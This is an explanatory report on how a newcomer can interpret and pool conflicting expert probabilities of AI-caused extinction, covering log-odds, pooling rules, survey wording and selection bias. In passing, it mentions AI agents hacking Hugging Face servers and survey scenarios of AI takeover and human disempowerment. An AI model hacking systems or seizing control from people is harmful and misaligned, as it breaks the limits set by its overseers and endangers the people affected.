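# How a non-specialist can combine conflicting expert estimates of AI catastrophe

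## The range of expert estimates and the newcomer's problem

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many of them express the probability as a percentage, informally called p(doom). Bloggers and AI researchers used the term among themselves from about 2009, and newspapers picked it up in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous researchers began to warn publicly about AI. Some people use "doom" to mean the death of every human, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or disempowerment, which is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

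In late 2026, published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Scribner (2026) collected several of them on 9 September in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. A week later, Shendruk (2026) listed more in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but argued that readers should ignore them all. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* supply the rest.

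| Person | Position | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher, University of Louisville | 99.99% | in a report of September 2026 | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | over 95% | in a report of September 2026 | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks | director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | in a report of September 2026 | Shendruk |
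| Dario Amodei | chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | 25% | 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk | chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | about 20% | in a report of September 2026 | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate, pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | August 2026 | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% within a decade | September 2026 | Axios |
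| Sam Altman | chief executive of OpenAI | above 0% | in a report of September 2026 | Shendruk |
| Yann LeCun | founder of AMI Labs, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% | April 2024 | TechRadar |

Yampolskiy and LeCun, at opposite ends of the table, have each given different answers at different times. Yampolskiy gave 99.999999% in 2024, according to TechRadar, and 99.9% within the next century in IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). LeCun now prefers comparisons to numbers. Scribner reports that he called any guess a wild one and said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports no softening of his view since.

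In an interview that Fortune quotes, Hinton said the chance that AI takes control from humans is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that pretty much all the experts can agree on that. Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates both fall outside even this range. Hinton has called his own estimate of 10–20% a "wild guess".

### How the numbers reached the public

For years these figures circulated mostly among specialists. Then, in the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted over 110 million views of the post. Hubinger, who works on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own figure for AI killing all humans: ">10% within the next decade". The number quickly became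 a headline, as in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Fewer reports mentioned that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, as TechSpot notes, and worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, that might emerge once AI systems start improving themselves. Shendruk also changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

Other researchers backed the warning within days. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It is hard to say why this exchange caught on when earlier warnings had not. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests it was because the exchange came soon after AI agents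 had hacked servers at the company Hugging Face, or possibly because of the cheerful exclamation mark in Hubinger's post.

The same number means different things to different audiences. Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Hinton encourages this everyday reading. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science", Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when someone with Hubinger's title says "10%", most non-technical people take it for an expert estimate, even though nobody has ever observed an AI-caused extinction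 and no field has a record of predicting one.

### The newcomer

Suppose someone first came to the subject that autumn through the IBTimes UK headline of 2 October, which includes the 99.9% figure but leaves other researchers' lower estimates to the line underneath. Frightened, they look up the reasoning behind the figure and find it convincing. Then they find a rebuttal, which also convinces them until they read a reply to it. After a few evenings of this, they can't say which side argues better, but they still think of the risk as close to certain, mainly because they started with that estimate.

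A newcomer who happened to read the news a day earlier could have ended up calm on equally little evidence. Forlini's article, with LeCun's "zero concerns" in its headline, came out on 1 October, and nothing about AI changed overnight between the two stories.

The mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers was until recently unsure how worried to be, and he decided to work through the arguments himself. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes debates like this one as layered. The bottom layer contains the arguments that occur to anyone who starts thinking about the issue, the next contains the standard rejoinders, the one above that contains the rejoinders to those, and so on. He now thinks his own early reasons for doubt came from the bottom layer. He had brought them to a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025,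 and he suspects they were part of the reason the recording was never released.

The layers also make the newcomer's sense of being convinced a poor guide. An argument from any layer sounds strong to someone who has not heard the next one, and the newcomer does not know how many layers remain.

Gowers is a trained mathematician and had accepted a seat on the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, advantages that most people lack. Even so, he put off the reading for a long time, partly because he feared the moral duties he might discover. After doing a good deal of it, he describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. The reading was still useful, because he now knows which objections have answers, and he could not have learned that by averaging other people's numbers. But this method is slow, and he does not yet have an estimate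 he would urge on anyone else.

The newcomer's practical alternative is to defer, which means adopting another person's credence, wholly or in part, because that person holds it. With experts this far apart, the newcomer still has to decide whom to defer to and how much.

### Credence, odds and log-odds

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow should consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays if humans go extinct, so a person's credence in extinction has to show up in other choices, such as whether to save for old age.

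The *odds* are the credence divided by its complement, p/(1−p). A credence of 20% gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or odds of 1 to 4. The credence is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.25 convert back to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Odds make differences between credences near 0% or 100% easier to see. Credences of 99% and 99.99% differ by less than one percentage point, but their odds, 99 to 1 and 9,999 to 1, differ by a factor of about a hundred.

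*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. For 20% that is ln(0.25), about −1.39, and for 80% it is +1.39. A credence of 50% has log-odds of zero, and certainty in either direction is infinitely far from it. Yampolskiy's three figures, 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999999%, lie within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, and most readers would treat them as one opinion. Their log-odds, however, are 6.9, 9.2 and 18.4. LeCun's "under 0.01%" is anything below −9.2, so the odds at Yampolskiy's 99.99% are at least roughly a hundred million times LeCun's.

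### Weights, pooling and the refusal to choose

A *weight* is an expert's share of influence on a combined estimate, and the weights sum to 1. If there are three experts and one counts twice as much as each of the others, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

*Pooling* means combining several estimates into one. If one expert gives a probability of 10% and another gives 30%, linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20% with equal weights, and 15% if the lower expert has a weight of 0.75. Geometric pooling, which averages the log-odds, gives about 18% with equal weights. The choice of rule makes little difference in this example, but it makes a large difference when one of the experts is close to certain.

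With weights in hand it is easier to see what happens when the newcomer declines to choose. "I can't judge this, so I'll stay out of it" sounds modest. The trouble is that the newcomer already has a credence, the one the headline left them with. Say they know of one expert at 95% and another at 5%, and they themselves feel about 90% sure of disaster. If that feeling were a linear pool, the weight *w* on the pessimist would have to satisfy

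0.95*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.90,

which gives *w* = 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. The pessimist has seventeen times the weight of the other expert. The newcomer never decided on that ratio and would probably struggle to defend it. It came from the order in which they read two articles. There may be good reasons to give a pessimist so much weight, but having read them first isn't one.

Other ways of abstaining have the same problem. Saying fifty-fifty because nobody knows means adopting a figure twice Amodei's, and dismissing the subject comes close to adopting LeCun's. A person can hold a range instead of a single number, as Hinton does, and this is often more honest. But a range from 0 to 100% doesn't help with any decision, and to narrow it the newcomer must again choose whose figures to use as its ends. These estimates can affect real decisions. Gowers asks himself whether, if he came to believe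 in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

Shendruk would reject any attempt to combine the estimates. On that view a p(doom) is a hunch written as a percentage, and combining expert predictions turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". This is partly right, since a pooled figure is not a measurement and pooling cannot add knowledge that none of the experts had. But if the objection succeeds, it counts against the 99.9% in the headline as much as against any average, so the newcomer should discard both and go back to whatever they believed before reading the headline. There is some evidence on the separate question of whether experts' hunches are better than other people's.

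### An example panel

Real estimates differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to see what a pooling rule does to them. For a cleaner comparison, this example uses five imaginary experts with equal weight, who all estimate the probability of the same event over the same period.

| Expert | Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| B | 3% | 1 to 32.3 | −3.48 |
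| C | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| D | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| E | 95% | 19 to 1 | +2.94 |

The panel roughly imitates what a newcomer faces, with several low or moderate estimates and one very high one. It is not a sample of real opinion, which has extremes further out in both directions. How isolated E looks depends on the scale. In percentages, A to D lie within 19 points of one another, and E is 75 points above D. In log-odds, A and D are 3.2 apart and D and E are 4.3 apart, which is still the largest gap on the panel but much closer in size to the spread from A to D.

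The newcomer's next steps are to check what each real estimate means, choose which experts to count, and compare pooling rules on this panel. The report then covers how to weight the experts, the case for trusting the most pessimistic expert alone, and a worked example of how far the newcomer should revise their own estimate.

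## Checking what each number means

Real experts rarely all estimate the probability of one event over one period, as the five on the example panel do. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a public list of estimates, cautions that the people on it are answering at least four different questions, including whether AI will kill everyone and whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity. An average of answers to different questions isn't an estimate of anything, so before pooling the numbers, the newcomer has to find out which event each expert had in mind, by what date and under what conditions, and how much thought they gave the figure.

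### Which event

Experts' estimates are much higher for milder events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median AI expert (the one in the middle when all the answers are put in order) gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The survey also asked about *AI catastrophe*, an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of that by the same date at 1% or 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the experts' estimate of the risk of an AI disaster.

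Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes an MIT study whose experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic outcome" within five years. The study defined that as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", so a financial loss alone would be enough. For scale, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025. This definition matters when comparing the study's estimates with LEAP's answers, which sound far less alarming.

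Even for the worst outcomes, an estimate can depend on how the question defines them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in spring 2023 and asked them how likely AI was to cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. One skeptic's estimate changed partly because they reread the question. It rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after they noticed that a collapse followed by extinction in 2120 would count, then fell to 0.2%, partly after they worked out that an economy that small would mean at least 85% of people had died.

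The definition leaves out takeovers that people survive. If AI systems held power permanently while the economy grew and millions of people lived on under them, that would count as neither extinction nor collapse. The most worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% because they now gave more weight to an AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone, or not immediately. They thought the AI might keep some humans alive to trade with distant aliens. They put 10% on a takeover without extinction. If the researchers had asked about disempowerment, this person might well have stayed at 65%.

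No fixed factor converts the probability of one event into the probability of another. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. Their final medians for existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. The skeptics' median was therefore about eight times as high for the milder event, while the worried group's was only 1.6 times as high. One possible reason is that skeptics think killing people in remote places would be much harder than killing most of humanity.

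The newcomer can treat an expert's extinction figure as a minimum for the same expert's disempowerment figure, because if AI kills everyone, humanity has also lost control of its future. It doesn't set a maximum. Gowers makes this kind of check easy by stating at the start that he means only extinction.

### Under what conditions

Each of LEAP's two figures for 2050 applies to a different scenario. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of AI catastrophe in each scenario, and their median answers are below.

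| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The event and the panel are the same in all six cells, yet the highest figure is 125 times the lowest. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

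To get a single figure from the last column, the newcomer needs a view on how fast AI will progress. If *q* is the probability of rapid progress, and there are only these two scenarios, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is

2% × (1 − *q*) + 10% × *q*.

This comes to 4% if *q* is 25% and 8% if *q* is 75%. So two experts can agree about how dangerous each kind of world would be and still give overall figures that differ by a factor of two. Someone who averaged 2% and 10% as though they came from two disagreeing experts would be setting *q* at 50% without noticing.

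A reader can easily pick up the wrong value for *q*. The institute asked LEAP experts what share of their panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for events. An early report presented the result, 23%, as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. But someone can expect 23% of a panel to choose the rapid scenario and still be nearly certain that most of the panel won't. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel.

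The scenarios also have their own deadline. If AI overtakes the best humans in 2033, it will have missed that deadline and the 10% won't apply, though the dangers might be much the same. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked the panel when it expected the rapid scenario to arrive. That question is more useful for deciding how much weight to give the lower row of the table.

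Estimates also depend on how the expert expects people to respond to the risk, which experts often leave unstated. One of the worried participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues cut their estimate from 60% to 30% in two months, partly because public concern had made a slowdown or halt in AI research look more likely. An estimate for a world without any pause would presumably have fallen less. A comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) gives the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone was sure it would be diverted, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but people would still need to divert it. Similarly, a low estimate from an expert who expects strict safety rules is not an argument against those rules. The MIT study avoids some of this ambiguity because its highest figure, 21.5%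 for AI with dangerous capabilities, is conditional on companies staying on their current course.

### By what date

Hubinger's figure is over 10% within a decade, and the median LEAP expert's figure under rapid progress is 10% by 2100. They look alike. To compare them, the newcomer could assume that the danger is the same every year. On Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10%, humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving one decade. From late 2026 to 2100 there are about 7.4 decades, so the chance of extinction by then is

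1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, or 54%.

In general, a probability *p* over *t* years becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*t*) over *T* years. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 gives 74%, which is too high because it counts the danger of later decades even in futures where humanity has already died out. After this conversion, Hubinger's estimate is more than five times LEAP's, without accounting for extinction being much worse than the death of a tenth of humanity.

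The formula's constant rate is a poor fit for superintelligence, the danger that worries Hubinger, because superintelligence would arrive only once, if at all. A constant rate suits dangers like asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one year as in another. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. The first multiplies an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade by a 12.5% chance that its arrival ends in extinction. The second multiplies 20% by 50%. If both are certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2100, and think the danger is over once humanity survives the arrival, their estimates for 2100 are 12.5% and 50%, but the formula gives 54% for both.

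We can try the formula on answers that Rosenberg and colleagues collected. They asked how likely AI was to cause any of several very bad outcomes (extinction, the loss of half the population, or a steep fall in human well-being) in each of three periods. These were the median answers.

| Group | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Skeptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% |

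If the worried group's 35% reflected a constant yearly risk, the following century would add about another 28%, but the group's answer was 3%. For the skeptics, the same formula predicts 9%, and they gave 12%. A constant rate is therefore a tolerable guess for people who expect trouble to build up over centuries, but it is wrong by a factor of nine for people who expect one dangerous transition. The second kind of expert also tends to give the high estimates that a frightened newcomer most wants to convert.

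*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023), a document comparing AI with past events, aggregates 50-year, 10-year and per-event estimates separately, because some risks make sense as yearly rates and others as the risk from a single event, such as an invention. The newcomer can do the same, with one column for each kind. For example, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI more intelligent than humans will kill everyone at roughly one in two. The estimate is for a specific event and cause but has no date, so it belongs with the per-event figures. Comparing it with Hubinger's ten-year figure is informative, but to average the two, the newcomer would have to guess when such AI will arrive.

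### A remark or a forecast

Some of the figures in circulation come from weeks of work, and others from a moment in an interview. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by offering a p(doom) of 15% as a sign that she was a techno-optimist. She probably did not mean that about one future in seven ends in catastrophe. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark that Harford quotes with approval. Anyone who cites the 10% should include that caveat.

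People's estimates can change a lot when they spend more time on a question. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates would change if, by 2030, AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on the question, they treated such events as one of the worst possible signs. When they spent about an hour on it, their median estimate of existential catastrophe after such events was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

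Long deliberation doesn't make the numbers reliable, though. The skeptics in the project spent a median of 80 hours on it, yet one of them raised their own estimate a hundredfold along the way, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, and admitted that the last tenfold step had "very little in the way of logic" behind it. Another discovered that a typing error had made their first figure at least ten times too low. Changes this small barely show in percentages, but in log-odds the first skeptic moved by 4.6, as far as someone who goes from 50% to 99%. The newcomer should therefore give less weight to the last few zeros or nines of any estimate near 0% or 100%, as well as to casual remarks.

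### Whether to use the numbers at all

Some critics think checking the numbers doesn't help because they have no basis to check. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case most fully, and call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster could convince a doubter with past cases or a theory, but that AI extinction has neither. An insurer can price a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Scientists can use physics to work out the risk from huge asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics, so forecasters are left with personal judgement.

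They argue that a good track record doesn't justify trusting such judgements either. If two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1%, that one will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing the more accurate forecaster score better under a logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under a rule based on squared errors.

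Shendruk relies on their essay when rejecting p(doom). Gold contrasts such figures with forecasts by epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, who could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Harford doubts that even a correct number would be very useful. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

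Much of this criticism is right, and it is a good reason to distrust any decimal places. But the critics still accept some uses for probability estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these forecasts in public policy, where governments would restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A newcomer who wants to know how frightened to be is also a private decision maker. Gold, too, accepts that assigning probabilities to uncertain beliefs can help people compare those beliefs and revise them when new information comes in.

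People also act on vague beliefs all the time, often sensibly. Gowers joined the advisory panel of the new institute because he didn't know how worried to be and thought the stakes were too high to ignore the question. Its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, wants everyone to help, and Gowers illustrates why with a calculation that doesn't use p(doom). If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1 is also a guess, so the example shows only that a decision can depend on how much an action changes the risk, even when the level of risk is very uncertain.

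Where the level does matter, the newcomer can express doubt as a range, such as 2% to 20%. Spending a few more evenings on the subject is worthwhile anywhere in that range, and so is continuing to save for old age. Leaving a job to work on AI safety might make sense at 20% but not at 2%, and the newcomer needs to narrow the range only for a decision like that. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. One reader suggested in reply that the policies should also do good if the risk is high, which seems a fair amendment.

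Some evidence is available. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict AI-caused disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens, which nobody could do after an extinction. A surprising number of smaller disasters would be a reason to revise the estimates for larger ones, though how much they reveal about extinction is a matter of judgement.

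The objection also applies to reassuring figures. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on why forecasters might overestimate the risk. They defend this in a footnote, arguing that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions should have to justify them to everyone else. That is a reasonable rule for political argument, but it gives a newcomer no reason to believe the low estimates, which also have no past cases or tested theory behind them. Even these two critics use a threshold that they do not derive from data. They say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their threshold at roughly 0.015%.

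## Choosing whom to count

Once the newcomer has settled on an event and a deadline, they need people whose estimates they can pool. Lists of famous names are the easiest to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, has a typical list of eleven people, from Yampolskiy at 99.9% to LeCun at under 0.01%. If ranges are replaced by their midpoints, the median estimate is 20% and the mean is 41%. But in a 2023 survey of people who publish AI research, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

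Part of the gap probably comes from how people get onto such lists. A compiler can include only people who have stated a figure in public, and journalists prefer to quote striking figures. As a made-up example, suppose 50 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk above 50%, and reporters quote one in ten of them but only one in 200 of the others. Even if every quote is accurate, a list compiled from these reports would include about five researchers from each group, so 5% of the field would make up about half the list.

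Fame also helps people with low estimates get onto the lists. LeCun is on so many partly because he is the best-known person to dismiss the danger. But people who think the risk is tiny often give no number. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of current AI methods, has said only that extinction is "pretty unlikely", and Narayanan and Kapoor object to such figures on principle. These missing numbers probably make the listed estimates higher overall, though it's hard to say by how much. A survey at least starts from a defined set of people, so a reader can ask who is missing.

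### Researchers who had published papers

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three randomly assigned questions that differed in the cause or the deadline.

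| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean of 14.4% often appears next to the figure of 2,778 researchers, but it comes from only 655 of them. Newspapers also tended to leave out part of the event the question asked about. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction alone.

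The middle row is about losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Yet the researchers who saw that version gave a median twice as high, and a smaller survey in 2022 found the same thing. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, wording alone may explain a twofold difference between surveys.

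A more common objection is that 85% of the researchers didn't respond, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Some groups responded less often than others, but the resulting errors don't all push the estimate in the same direction. Women, who expected less extreme outcomes, were less likely to take part, but so were people who had taken their first degree in Asia, who gave higher estimates of the risk.

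Suppose the objection is right anyway, and researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave an answer that high. If *s* is the true share in the whole field, the share among respondents is

2*s*/(1 + *s*),

and setting this to 0.41 and 0.51 gives *s* of about 0.26 and 0.34. The median for the field might well be below 5% in that case. But a quarter to a third of the people who publish AI research would still see at least a 10% chance of something like the end of humanity, so worry on that scale is not confined to a fringe.

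The answers are also three years old. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome stayed at 5%, as in 2016. Either most researchers think the danger doesn't depend much on when such AI arrives, or people write 5% to mean small but not negligible. Grace's team ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026, when the creator of the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) extended its deadline to wait for them.

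### People the risk had already drawn in

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", which is close to the 100-year version of the researchers' question. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

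Sampling error is too small to explain the 20-point gap between the two means. The standard error of a mean (roughly, how far it is likely to be off by chance) is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. For the researchers this is 22.2/√655, or about 0.9 percentage points, and for the attendees it is 24.2/√59, or about 3.2 points. Some of the gap may come from the two years of AI progress between the surveys, but most of it probably comes from who was surveyed. Surveying ten times as many people from the same circles as the attendees would give a more precise mean, but it would be just as unrepresentative of AI researchers in general.

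Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to make a career of reducing it, and the lowest answer from any attendee was 5%, the same as the researchers' median. The invitations may also have left out some of the most alarmed people. Critics complained that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion over groups such as campaigners for a pause in AI development and the circle around Yudkowsky. The effect of publishing answers only with consent is harder to guess, since people at either extreme might prefer to keep theirs private. The 25% is also not an estimate of extinction. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

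An audience at Harvard gave even higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the first version of the AI researchers' question, but added the condition that AI development goes unimpeded and offered a choice of ranges instead of a blank box. Before the event, the median attendee chose the range from 40% to 60%, and the mean was about 50%. The added condition may have raised the answers somewhat, but the paper also points to self-selection. Three groups answering much the same question therefore gave medians of 5%, 25% and about 50%, and a newcomer who saw only one of these results could not tell how much it depended on the group.

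### Experts beside forecasters

Other surveys compare experts with people who merit attention for different reasons, such as *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions, mostly about world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various disasters. They explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, with bonuses for success, but few changed their minds. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction.

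| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

These estimates predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the month after the tournament ended, so they are better read as history than as current opinion. They are still useful for seeing how the selection of experts can affect a result. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and in which concern about AI is common. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). One reader suggested that the experts who agreed to spend months debating catastrophe with strangers were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would make them more receptive to arguments about AI risk. Nobody seems to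 have tested this, but the meetup attendance and dropout rates both suggest that a more typical group of AI experts might have given a median below 3%.

It is less clear which way selection biases the superforecasters' estimates. They earned the name on questions that resolved within about two years, and doing well on those may have taught them to treat dramatic change as unlikely. But not all skilled forecasters give low estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

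The medians also obscure enormous disagreement. Among the 88 superforecasters in the data on the 2100 question, the highest answer is about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. In log-odds, that is a range of at least 25. Yampolskiy's 99.9% and LeCun's 0.01%, from the list of famous names, are only 16.1 apart, so by this measure the superforecasters disagree more than the two ends of the public debate. Much of their range comes from differences between tiny probabilities, and those differences deserve little trust. Even so, a report that "superforecasters think the risk is 0.38%" gives only the median of widely spread answers. The 29 AI experts had less extreme low answers, but apart from two outliers they still ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

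Some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of expressing small probabilities. In a related test, the institute asked members of the public about extinction. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but nearly a million times lower among those who saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". An employee of the institute thought that experts would be less affected because they usually had views already. A critic pointed out that the effect could be much weaker among experts and still lower their estimates ten-thousandfold. This is a good reason to give the public's figures little weight, and to be wary of anyone's figure below about 1%.

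### The LEAP panel

LEAP, the institute's panel that produced the conditional forecasts in the previous section, has a more careful design. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe drawing up lists of highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan, the critic of extinction probabilities, co-authored the paper.

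Unusually, they also compared the experts they invited with those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, on a deliberately broad definition, were 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of top AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. The team corrects for this by reweighting. If they reweighted only by ties to effective altruism, each respondent with ties would count as 14/28, or half a person, and each of the others as 86/72, or about 1.2. If the average estimate were 20% among people with ties and 4% among the rest, this would lower the overall average from 8.5% to 6.2%.

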